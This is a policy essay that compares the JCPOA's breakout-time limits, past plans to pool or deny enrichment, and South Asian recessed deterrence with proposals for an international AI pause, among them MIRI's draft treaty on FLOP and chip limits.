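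The JCPOA's nuclear limits are set out in *Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, and apply to things that inspectors can count, weigh or look at. The agreement did not guarantee a breakout time of one year. Each government estimated for itself how many months of breakout time the limits provided.

For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest and least productive type, at its main plant at Natanz. It removed more than 13,000 others, about two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These went into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could replace a broken IR-1 with one from storage, but could make new IR-1s only if the spare stock fell to 500.

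For 15 years Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to that level. It had to dilute any excess or exchange it abroad for natural uranium. Its stockpile fell by 98 per cent.

Iran would have to keep diluting or exporting enriched uranium to stay under the stockpile limit, because its permitted centrifuges would produce about 100 kg a month. In his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) estimated that a stock of more than about 1,200 kg could bring breakout time below six months. Iran would reach that point in nine months if it stopped diluting and exporting. Inspectors would see the gradual buildup, but the other governments would have to respond without an obvious moment of crisis. Albright, who was president of the Institute for Science and International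 Security, wanted them to agree in advance on a graduated set of smaller penalties for such cases.

Iran had built a second enrichment plant underground at Fordow. The agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium or keeping any nuclear material there for 15 years. Iran kept 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at the site, some to produce stable isotopes and the rest idle. Fordow was small compared with Natanz, but it added capacity, and a government that relied on air strikes as its last resort could be less confident of stopping a breakout underground.

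Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have given it plutonium. It removed the reactor's core vessel and agreed to fill the vessel's openings with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a new design. The Arms Control Association expected the new reactor to make less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, so producing one significant quantity would take more than eight years. Iran also promised to send the spent fuel abroad and not to reprocess any for 15 years. Without these terms, the one-year breakout time for uranium would have meant much less, because a state can choose its fastest route to a bomb.

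A limit on the number of centrifuges does little if each one becomes several times as productive, so the deal also restricted research on better centrifuges. Iran could test only named advanced types, in small numbers, and without accumulating enriched uranium. Before building a prototype of a new design for mechanical testing, it needed approval from the Joint Commission, the body through which the parties supervised the deal.

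Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily and read seals and enrichment levels electronically. They also tracked uranium from the ore stage and counted the rotor tubes and bellows used in centrifuges. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site and formally requested access, the process could take up to 24 days: 14 for the agency and Iran to reach agreement, seven for the Joint Commission to advise, and three for Iran to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Twenty-four days is short compared with a one-year breakout time, though it may be long enough to clear out a small hidden site.

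Iran had to buy nuclear-related goods through an approved channel, where a single participating government could block a sale. Governments had at most 30 working days to review each purchase, and Albright thought this was too short for many governments.

### How the limits added up to a year

Enrichment takes a known amount of work, so the basic calculation is a division:

breakout time = work still to be done ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year).

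In a fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimated that an IR-1 centrifuge produces between 0.75 and 1 separative work unit a year. He calculated that 9,000 of them, at one unit each and starting from natural uranium, would need six to seven months to make enough material for a weapon. That implies about 4,900 units of work, close to the usual estimate of 5,000. In October 2015 the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks Iran's programme, estimated that the same number of machines would need less than two months if they started from Iran's stored low-enriched uranium. That implies at most 1,500 units, because more than two-thirds of the work had already been done in enriching the stored uranium.

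These two estimates show why Iran had to give up both machines and material. Cutting 9,000 working machines to 6,000 and leaving the stockpile alone would have lengthened the breakout time from two months to only three. Removing the stockpile and leaving the machines would have lengthened it to six or seven months. Doing both gives a little under ten months if each machine does one unit a year, or 13 months if it does 0.75. Neither figure accounts for the 300 kg of material that Iran could keep.

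Albright's institute had developed a more detailed model with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. For about 6,000 IR-1s, roughly the number left at Natanz and Fordow together, the institute estimated an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a worst case of 11 to 12. This agreed with the administration's figure, if the stored centrifuges stayed in storage.

| Centrifuges | Uranium to start from | Breakout time | Estimate |
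|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s | Natural uranium | 6–7 months | Washington Institute |
| 9,000 IR-1s | Stored low-enriched uranium | Under 2 months | Wisconsin Project |
| 6,000 IR-1s | 300 kg low-enriched | 12–14 months | Albright |
| The same, with stored IR-1s reinstalled | 300 kg low-enriched | 9–10 months | Albright |
| The same, with stored IR-2ms reinstalled first | 300 kg low-enriched | 6–7 months | Albright |
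| 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines (June 2020) | 1,088 kg low-enriched | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |

### Why the estimates differed

The largest disagreement about the deal's first ten years was over the idle machines. They included about 1,200 IR-2ms, a newer model that Albright expected to do about four units of work a year each. Together the IR-2ms could do about 4,800 units a year, roughly as much as all the machines Iran was allowed to run at Natanz. He calculated that breakout would take six or seven months if Iran reinstalled them first.

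Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had told the Senate that reinstalling all the dismantled equipment would take Iran two to three years. That implies a rate of two to just over three cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) a month, close to the two that Albright assumed. But Iran did not need to reinstall everything, and could have its best machines, the IR-2ms, back in place within about three months. Albright was less sure that they would work, because Iran had never run them at the main Natanz plant. He took no position on the deal, but wanted the IR-2ms dismantled in a way that would make them hard or impossible to reuse.

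Breakout estimates also differed because analysts made different assumptions about centrifuge performance. More than a decade of IAEA reports had shown what an IR-1 could do, and the United States reportedly ran some of its own to check. The newer centrifuges had no comparable public record. This is partly why estimates for June 2020, when Iran was exceeding the limits after the American withdrawal, ranged from three to six months.

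The estimates for year 13 of the deal, when Iran would have been adding better centrifuges, varied even more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) cut its figure from six months to four after the institute's staff saw Iran's unpublished plans. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* put it at about ten weeks. When governments were discussing a return to the deal, JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank that opposed the return, estimated 6.5 months for the revived version because Iran had built many more advanced machines. The steps in that estimate add up to 26.2 weeks, which is six calendar months, so converting weeks to months added two weeks to the estimate.

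Some of these analysts had political reasons to prefer a high or low number, but their estimates could have differed this much without bias. Inspectors could confirm every limit in the JCPOA while competent people disagreed about whether Iran was 12 months from a weapon's worth of material or six. The negotiators did not have to settle this because they set the limits in numbers of centrifuges and kilograms of uranium. That made agreement easier, since each government could trust its own model. It also meant Iran had never promised to stay a year away, so a new estimate of six months would not have put it in violation.

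### Defining an AI pause by its breakout time

An online essay published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, models a pause in AI development on the JCPOA. Many pause proposals start from a fixed limit on the capability of models, the size of a training run or the number of chips one owner can hold. The essay instead proposes choosing the minimum time a skilled, well-funded team should need to build dangerous AI, then setting limits that preserve it. It suggests defining dangerous AI either as AI that can improve itself with full autonomy or as AI that can carry out biological attacks on people.

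The essay starts with breakout time because AI models can help build their successors, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than going from 60 to 80. A harmless model could therefore leave a cheater too close to a dangerous one to be caught in time. The essay contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material does not speed up work on the rest. That contrast is a little too sharp, since Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium also put it much closer to a weapon than it looked. Still, a uranium stockpile does not make centrifuges run faster in the way that AI models can speed up work on their successors.

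The essay proposes an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, so that the true figure is very likely to be at least one. It argues that aiming for three years and getting one is better than aiming for one year and getting four months. It acknowledges that a year is somewhat arbitrary, but defends the choice because institutions are slow and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The wide margin is sensible, since estimates for Iran differed by a factor of two even though centrifuges are well understood and inspectors had counted them. AI research is much harder to predict, so a factor of three may not be enough.

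An agreement can allow better models without shortening the breakout time if it allows fewer chips. In the essay's example, a pause that allows GPT-6 and some number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that allows the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 and twice as many. Iran had a similar choice between centrifuges and stored uranium, but for AI no one has measured how many chips offset a given difference in models. Gan considers a larger gap, and assumes that research goes ten times faster with a top-expert model than with an engineering-level one. If research speed were proportional to chips, the owner of the better model would be limited to a tenth as many.

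A two-year minimum would probably require undoing some existing AI progress. The author thinks that full self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, and would destroy at least the weights (the trained parameters) of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's most capable models. But a cheater could start again from the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. On these figures, destroying the leading models would give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which could fall short of two years. Cuts in chips would have to make up the shortfall, and the author leaves the details of chip controls to others.

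The limits could also tighten later. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the body overseeing the pause could order the destruction of the best permitted model and fall back to the previous one. If someone released a powerful open-weight model, the body could reduce the number of chips that each owner may hold. A rule like this is necessary, since a fixed limit would protect less and less as methods improved. But it also gives a follower a reason to leak efficient methods, because a leak could force the leader to destroy a model that the follower never had.

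Tightening limits as the estimate changes would also require the parties to agree on one estimate, or to accept a referee whose estimate binds them. The JCPOA's drafters avoided this problem by fixing the limits, which let each party keep its own private estimate. A shared AI estimate would also be hard to test. American officials could check their assumptions about the IR-1 by running IR-1s, but checking an AI estimate in the same way would require letting a team begin the forbidden research and timing it.

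### One minimum for parties that start apart

The JCPOA set limits for Iran alone. The other governments that negotiated it, five of which had nuclear weapons, accepted no limits on their own nuclear programmes. An AI pause between the United States and China would have to limit both countries, and the same minimum breakout time would affect them very differently.

In the earlier example, Party A could break out in 3 months and Party B in 18. If the agreement requires a breakout time of at least 12 months from both, A would have to make its own four times as long. B would not have to change anything, and could even build up until it was only 12 months away. If research speed were proportional to chips, A would have to give up three-quarters of its chips, or fewer if it also destroyed its best models. The two parties could end up equally far from the forbidden capability, and A would have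 lost its lead.

Iran accepted a change of about this size to escape sanctions, since the JCPOA lengthened its breakout time by a factor of four to six. Nobody is imposing comparable sanctions on the AI leader, which would need another reason to make such deep cuts. It might fear what its own systems could do, or it might expect to lose its lead anyway.

The parties could instead set a separate minimum for each, based on how quickly the other can respond. Suppose inspectors need 2 months to discover a violation by either party. If A could then respond within 4 months, B's minimum would need to be just over 6. If B needed 10 months to respond to A, perhaps because it had to build data centres or persuade other countries to help, A's minimum would need to be just over 12. The leader would still face the stricter requirement, because the follower needs more warning. American negotiators would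 probably ask for the opposite, a short minimum for the United States and a long one for China, modelled on the nuclear order, in which some states keep their weapons and others promise not to build any.

B could accept a 6-month minimum for A only if it could respond in less than 4 months. One way would be to keep a reserve of chips for B to use once inspectors had confirmed a violation by A. The reserve would have to be outside B's control until then, or it would shorten B's own breakout time. If the chips that A gave up sat idle in its own data centres, A could break the seals and switch them back on, just as Iran could have reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges, but probably much faster. Destroying the chips or moving them abroad would make the minimum more reliable, but would cost A more.

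Force would be a much weaker last resort between the United States and China than it was against Iran. Samore thought a breakout time of a year was enough because it left time to destroy an enrichment plant. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a far worse war. They would have to rely mainly on sanctions or on restarting their own development. If Goldston was right that a year of sanctions would not have stopped Iran, an AI agreement would need either a longer minimum breakout time or a faster response that both sides had prepared in advance.

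## The view that the capability should be denied or pooled

The JCPOA left Iran with thousands of working centrifuges, and competent analysts could disagree over whether it would need 12 months or six to make enough material for a bomb. Some people conclude from such cases that no such margin is safe enough, even with inspections, and that individual states should not have enrichment or reprocessing plants at all. A country that needs reactor fuel could buy it, or own part of a plant that several countries run together.

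Their best argument is that a ban gives inspectors less to prove. If a state may lawfully enrich uranium, its plant looks much the same shortly before a breakout as it did ten years earlier. Inspectors must show that the quantities or the enrichment level are wrong, and other governments must agree that the problem is serious, which uses up the time available to respond. The state can also train engineers at a lawful plant and use it to justify purchases that would be useful for a hidden one. If no state may enrich, a single running centrifuge is a violation, whatever its purpose. A state that decides to arm must also build a plant first, which usually takes years.

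### The 1946 plan for international ownership

This argument is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, under the chairmanship of David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants unanimously concluded that inspecting national nuclear industries could not provide security.

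The consultants first looked for a workable inspection system. They gave up because peaceful and military programmes involve the same steps for much of their development, so inspectors would have to judge a government's purpose. By one estimate, guarding a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want a job looking for bad faith, and without them the agency would fall behind the technology it was policing. They were too pessimistic about the numbers, since the IAEA now inspects civil programmes worldwide with roughly 300 inspectors. But the IAEA has a more modest task, because it mostly audits material and does not try to keep track of every scientist.

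The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Governments and companies could run less dangerous reactors under licence. Barnard and colleagues wrote that it is much easier to discover "an operation that should not be going on at all" than the misuse of a lawful one. If anyone but the Authority opened a uranium mine, that would be a danger signal, and the consultants wanted such signals to come early enough for other nations to act, an early version of the timing test.

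The authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in. In the chapter on the authority's organisation, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants acknowledged that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They wanted to spread the plants among nations in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize the plants on theirs. They estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

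That one-year estimate is less reassuring than the one in the JCPOA, which measured the time needed to get enough material for a single weapon. It also rested on 1946 technology and partly on "denaturing", mixing in isotopes that make uranium or plutonium harder to use in a bomb. The consultants thought material taken from a licensed power reactor would need two or three years of work before it could yield a few weapons. Denaturing raised so many questions that, within two weeks of the report's publication, the Department of State (1946) announced that a group of Manhattan Project scientists had met to assess how much safety it offered. American officials later rejected the idea that an unfavourable mix of isotopes makes plutonium useless for weapons.

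The most difficult part of the plan was its sequence. The United States would keep its bombs and factories while the authority took control of raw materials, then hand over plants and knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year weapons programme. The chapter on the transition, also reproduced by Atomic Archive, says the United States would still be in "a favorable position" if the plan collapsed partway through.

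The same sequence would have required the Soviet Union to give up its route to a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no veto could block. The Soviet delegate proposed instead that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

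### Urenco and Eurodif

European governments later pooled enrichment on a smaller scale, as much for commercial reasons as for security. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco under a treaty signed in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. Urenco has plants in all three countries and in New Mexico, with a combined capacity of nearly 18 million separative work units a year. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and must approve any transfer of its technology elsewhere.

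Urenco's founders shared their centrifuge technology with one another, and it leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. His employer asked him to help translate centrifuge documents, and he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the IR-1 centrifuges that the JCPOA limited derive from a design he took from the Netherlands.

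A purely national programme can leak too, as the Manhattan Project did to the Soviet Union, but a shared programme has more possible sources of leaks because each partner brings its own contractors. Urenco now supplies centrifuges to France and to its own American plant as "black boxes", so the people who run these plants do not learn how to make the machines.

France founded Eurodif with several European partners in 1973. The partners paid for one large plant in southern France and received shares of its output, but from the start France kept the enrichment technology to itself. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10 per cent stake through a joint company with France. Iran also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion.

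After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its contracts and stopped paying. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused to deliver it. The dispute lasted until 1991, when France finished repaying Iran's loan and Iran kept its stake without any right to the uranium. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that they cannot rely on foreign enrichment. The complaint has some force, although Iran broke off the arrangement first. Eurodif kept enrichment technology from its shareholders, but Iran got its centrifuges from Khan.

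### Fuel reserves in Kazakhstan and Russia

Fuel reserves are meant to reassure countries that fear being cut off from supplies. The IAEA owns one at Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan, and Russia keeps another at Angarsk in Siberia. Angarsk also has an international enrichment centre in which other countries can hold shares without receiving the technology, much as in Eurodif.

| | IAEA bank, Oskemen | Russian reserve, Angarsk |
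|---|---|---|
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | 90 tonnes | About 120 tonnes |
| Fully stocked | December 2019 | December 2010 |
| Who paid | Donors, $150 million | Russia |
| Who may draw on it | IAEA members with full safeguards and no other source of fuel | IAEA members without nuclear weapons, if supply fails for political reasons |
| Price to the buyer | Full cost of restocking | Market price |
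| Publicly known withdrawals | None | None |

The $150 million for the IAEA bank should cover about 20 years, according to NucNet. A country can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, the agency has found no diversion of its declared material, and the IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards problem in that country. IAEA rules bar the buyer from enriching the uranium further, reprocessing it or passing it on without the agency's consent. The bank's stock is 300 times what the JCPOA let Iran keep, but a country without centrifuges can do little with it except make reactor fuel.

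The bank's 90 tonnes would typically fill one large reactor once or refuel it three times, according to the IAEA. This could cover one country's needs during a dispute with its supplier, but not a region's during a long embargo. Nobody has used either reserve, though that may only mean that the commercial market has worked. There is no clear case of a government giving up plans to enrich because these reserves existed.

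Both reserves also depend on politics. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the IAEA needed transit agreements with China and Russia before it could move uranium to and from the site (AKIpress, 2019). In November 2024 Russia restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States in retaliation for an American import ban. A country that relied on the Angarsk reserve might lose access to it in a dispute with Russia.

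Supporters of pooling reply that a customer can protect itself more cheaply than by building a plant. Reactor fuel is compact and keeps for years, so a utility can store several reloads. It can also buy from rival suppliers. In 2012 the United Arab Emirates signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six companies, including French, Russian and British ones. This approach works well for a country with a few reactors and good relations with many suppliers. It would not have helped Iran much, because most of the suppliers were aligned against it in its dispute.

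### Who has to go without

The UAE is the clearest case of a country that accepted denial in return for access. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory. It then bought four reactors from South Korea, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. The UAE gave up relatively little, since it had no enrichment industry to dismantle. It could also ask to reopen its own agreement if the United States gave another Middle Eastern country better terms.

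Saudi Arabia may test that condition. Its energy minister announced in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. In November, the US and Saudi governments declared that they had finished negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement. The Associated Press reported in February 2026 that documents the Trump administration sent to Congress left open the possibility of enrichment in Saudi Arabia under additional safeguards.

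American policy towards South Korea has moved in the same direction. Under a 2015 agreement, South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium supplied by the United States. In November 2025 Washington said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there, which was a large change in policy but did not yet grant permission. South Korea has also looked at an option closer to Eurodif. In August 2025 its state nuclear company agreed to explore investing in the expansion of an American enrichment plant in Ohio, which could secure fuel without an enrichment plant in South Korea.

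These cases show why many governments regard denial as unfair. Countries that already enrich keep their plants, and Japan has had long-term American consent to reprocess since 1988, while newcomers have to ask. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, made the most consistent proposal in 2003, which was to put all enrichment and reprocessing, including existing plants, under multinational control. The owners of those plants did not agree. The fuel bank avoids the problem because, according to the IAEA, it does not affect members' rights to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities, but this also means it does not deny the capability to any country.

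Even if the rules are unequal and the starting point was unfair, defenders of denial can argue that each new enrichment plant adds to the danger. They can also argue that a country with only a few reactors has little commercial reason to enrich its own uranium. That was true of the UAE, but the argument is less convincing for South Korea, which has more than 20 reactors and has bought about a third of its enriched uranium from Russia.

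### A consortium for Iran

In the spring of 2025, with Oman mediating, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and some of its Arab neighbours. They could not agree where to put the plant. The United States wanted Iran eventually to stop enriching on its own soil, although its written offer in late May reportedly allowed some low-level enrichment in the meantime. Iran would accept a consortium only if it could also keep its own enrichment or if the plant were in Iran. On 4 June, its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly refused to give up enrichment. Israel attacked Iran nine days later, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

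The idea returned in February 2026, when a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would consider joining a regional consortium if the United States recognised its right to enrich. American and Israeli attacks resumed at the end of that month.

The location mattered so much because each choice would have protected only one side. Foreign owners, and perhaps foreign staff, would have made secret diversion harder at a plant in Iran, but Iran could have expelled them and kept the centrifuges. With the plant abroad, any enrichment in Iran would have been the kind of unmistakable signal that Barnard and colleagues wanted. But Iran would have depended on a foreign host for its fuel, as it had with Eurodif, and would have had good reason to hide some centrifuges as insurance.

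### The MIRI draft agreement on AI

The nearest AI counterpart is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published in November 2025. The paper's draft treaty would bar members from training the most dangerous systems but let them keep their chips and keep using existing AI.

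The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models may have been trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would separately ban training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

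Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban would be impractical for an owner just below the limit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

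These limits would not last without controls on research. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so it also restricts research that would make training much more efficient. This goes further than the nuclear plans, because the consultants of 1946 wanted to leave most research open and reserve only work on explosives for the authority.

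Access to chips is the inducement to join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. This is a much stronger inducement than the IAEA fuel bank, which insures countries against a rare event. Access could be valuable to China as relief from American export controls.

However, the draft would leave China dependent. Selling chip-making equipment, even to another member, would require consensus on an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so the United States could keep refusing China the machines it needs to make its own advanced chips. China would then be in roughly Iran's position in Eurodif, entitled to a product but not to the means of making it. The drafters' reason for the rule is that a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave, but the rule is easier for the leader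 to accept than for the follower.

Other countries would have even less say. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provided for a 15-member council that would make most decisions by majority vote. The November version gives each of the two leading powers a veto. That makes it more acceptable to them, but every other member would be accepting limits that it could not vote to change.

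The rules on leaving are stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a departing state keep its plants. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a state would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and the other members could use that time to make sure it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. They might manage this with a small country, but nobody could easily take the chips of the United States or China against its will.

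Another weakness, which the drafters acknowledge, is that the chips would still exist, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. They suggest that if governments scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep both to preserve the economic benefits of today's AI, and rely on monitoring and enforcement to offset the added risk. The council could also cap chip production to prevent stockpiling.

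On the draft's assumptions about chip performance, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and complete a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, so four months is not an estimate of AI breakout time. But the draft would still leave its largest members with the means to carry out the training run it prohibits. A supporter of full denial would say that the draft repeats the JCPOA's mistake with the stored centrifuges.

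### Whether pooling moves the breakout to the host

Pooling enrichment lengthens the breakout time of partners that do without a plant, but it can shorten the host country's, because a commercial plant can be far more dangerous in the host's hands than a small national one. Urenco's Dutch plant has a capacity of about 5 million separative work units a year, enough to do the 5,000 units of work needed for one weapon in about nine hours. Converting such a plant to make weapons material would take much longer than that, but the delay would not come from a lack of capacity.

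The effect of pooling depends on where the chips are. Suppose Party A, with a breakout time of 3 months, and Party B, with 18, put all their AI data centres under a joint authority but leave the chips in place. A seizure would be obvious at once, so detection time would fall from 2 months to almost nothing. But the response would still take 4 months, and A would finish in 3. If B closed its data centres and used a joint one in A's territory, the gap between their breakout times would grow.

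Dividing the chips equally would narrow the gap. If breakout speed were proportional to the number of chips, A would have six times as many as B, and an equal split would give each a breakout time of about 5 months. With immediate detection and a 4-month response, both parties would pass the timing test by about a month. This applies the "strategic balance" of 1946 to data centres. But A would have to send B more than two-fifths of its chips, which would cut B's breakout time from 18 months to about 5. A would also probably keep an advantage in models and staff, so the real breakout times would not be equal.

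Nuclear agreements can avoid this problem by choosing a host that already has nuclear weapons. France and Russia had them long before they hosted Eurodif and the Angarsk reserve, so neither needed to seize anything to arm. An agreement to prevent superintelligence could not do the same, because no country has superintelligence yet and any host would gain something new by seizing the machines. A small neutral country would have the same temptation, and might also be unable to stop a larger country from taking them.

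Chip makers might be able to build AI chips that can be switched off remotely, a protection that the enrichment plants of 1946 and 2015 lacked. The *International Agreement* would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it could not verify. The drafters think that secure mechanisms for this would take two to five years to develop. The council acts by consensus, so a host that sat on it could veto an order to switch off chips the host had just seized, unless the council had delegated that power in advance and neither member could revoke the delegation.

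## The view that the ability to arm deters by itself: India and Pakistan before 1998

Some strategists have seen nuclear latency as a form of protection, rather than as a danger to be reduced through limits, bans and shared plants. An enemy may hold back if it knows that a state could have weapons ready in time. India and Pakistan relied on this idea, known as recessed deterrence, for about a decade before their nuclear tests of May 1998.

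### Two versions of the theory

*Critical Appraisal of Recessed Deterrence in South Asia* (Shahid, 2023) credits the term "recessed deterrence" to Jasjit Singh, an Indian air commodore who became a leading strategist. Singh wanted a capability that India could use in diplomacy at any time and turn into a working arsenal "within a defined time-frame". *India's Recessed Deterrence Posture* (Ghoshal, 2016) quotes his argument that such a capability would create a "fire-break" in a crisis, because an adversary would have to consider India's possible responses before going further.

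Singh's version allows a state to build warheads as long as it keeps them apart from its missiles and aircraft. In 1993 the American analyst George Perkovich proposed a stricter version, "non-weaponised deterrence", in which a state keeps the material and know-how to make weapons but assembles none. Both count as recessed deterrence in the broad sense.

Both are also meant to avoid the dangers of ready weapons. A warhead in storage is less likely to go off by accident, and a leader who needs days to prepare a strike has time to reconsider. Storage is cheaper too. Ghoshal quotes the strategist Ashley Tellis, who thought India's policy before 1998 provided "deterrence advantages without imposing any of the costs and risks" of deployment.

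Perkovich wanted India and Pakistan to put this into a verified agreement. Inspectors would first check that neither side had deployed ballistic missiles or modified aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, since these are much easier to see than a warhead. The two governments would then agree on how much preparation to allow, and add delays between the steps from the start of a crisis to a launch. Perkovich expected critics to say that two rivals who could both arm quickly would never be stable. He replied that countries likely to cheat would not reach such an agreement. This reply is not strong, because relations can get worse after the signing.

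### What the argument needs

Recessed deterrence works only if enough of the capacity survives a first attack, the state can turn what survives into weapons before the war ends, and the enemy knows both facts in advance.

General Krishnaswami Sundarji, a former head of India's army, thought unassembled bomb parts could meet the first two conditions. If India scattered them widely, an attacker would have to find them all and be certain that it had. India could bring the parts together within hours or days. A few bombs would be enough, since no Chinese planner could be sure of protecting every major city.

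Ghoshal adds that keeping warheads and missiles apart forces an attacker to choose which to destroy. But the attacker needs to destroy only one of them. If each has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the other, the chance that both survive is 49 per cent. Separation helps only if the state has spares of both, hidden in several places.

Scattering also protects a stockpile much better than it protects a factory. A state that has not yet made its fissile material depends on a few large plants that it cannot move. The state also has to convince its enemy that the capacity exists without showing where all of it is, so that the capacity can survive an attack.

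### How ready the two countries were

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called the test peaceful, and did not test again until 1998. Pakistan started a weapons programme after losing the 1971 war with India, and by the mid-1980s it was enriching uranium at Kahuta with Abdul Qadeer Khan's centrifuges. In February 1992 its foreign secretary told an American newspaper that Pakistan had the components for at least one nuclear device. Down To Earth's *Safe deterrent* (1993), which summarises an article by Perkovich, reports that the CIA believed that year that neither country kept "assembled or deployed nuclear bombs".

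Outsiders found it hard to compare India and Pakistan. In a 1993 chapter in UNIDIR's *Nuclear Deterrence*, Singh put India in the top class of threshold states, with Japan and Germany, and Pakistan in the lowest, with Iraq and North Korea. He ranked them largely by their ability to design and run power reactors, which is a poor guide to how soon a state could use a weapon. Yet he wrote in the same chapter that Pakistan was the only state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that had officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

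India may have been less ready than its rivals assumed. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani, who interviewed Indian officials, concluded that India had no reliable way to deliver a nuclear weapon until the mid-1990s. If he is right, Sundarji's estimate of hours or days was too optimistic when he made it. Pakistan may still have been deterred, because deterrence depended on what it believed India could do.

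### The crises of 1986–87 and 1990

In the winter of 1986–87, India held a very large military exercise called Brasstacks in the desert near Pakistan. Pakistan feared that it was cover for an invasion and moved its armoured reserves towards the border. India then sent reinforcements. In early February, the two governments agreed to start pulling their troops back.

The best-known nuclear signal from this crisis came too late to end it. In late January Khan indicated in an interview with an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb, but no newspaper published the interview until 1 March, after the withdrawal had begun. Indian leaders may already have suspected that Pakistan had the bomb, but there is little evidence that they held back for this reason.

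The 1990 crisis began with an uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan supported the uprising, and both countries moved troops. In May, President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to Islamabad and New Delhi to calm the two governments. In 1993 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that Pakistan had prepared aircraft for a nuclear attack. American diplomats who had served in the region disputed his report, and military attachés who toured the border had found no sign that either army was about to attack.

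The American scholar Devin Hagerty argued that the fear of nuclear escalation made both governments more careful. That is plausible but hard to test on a crisis that may never have come close to war. Supporters of recessed deterrence can also point out that India and Pakistan fought no full-scale war between 1971 and 1998. But Pakistan probably could not have built a weapon before the mid-1980s, so something else must explain roughly the first half of that peace.

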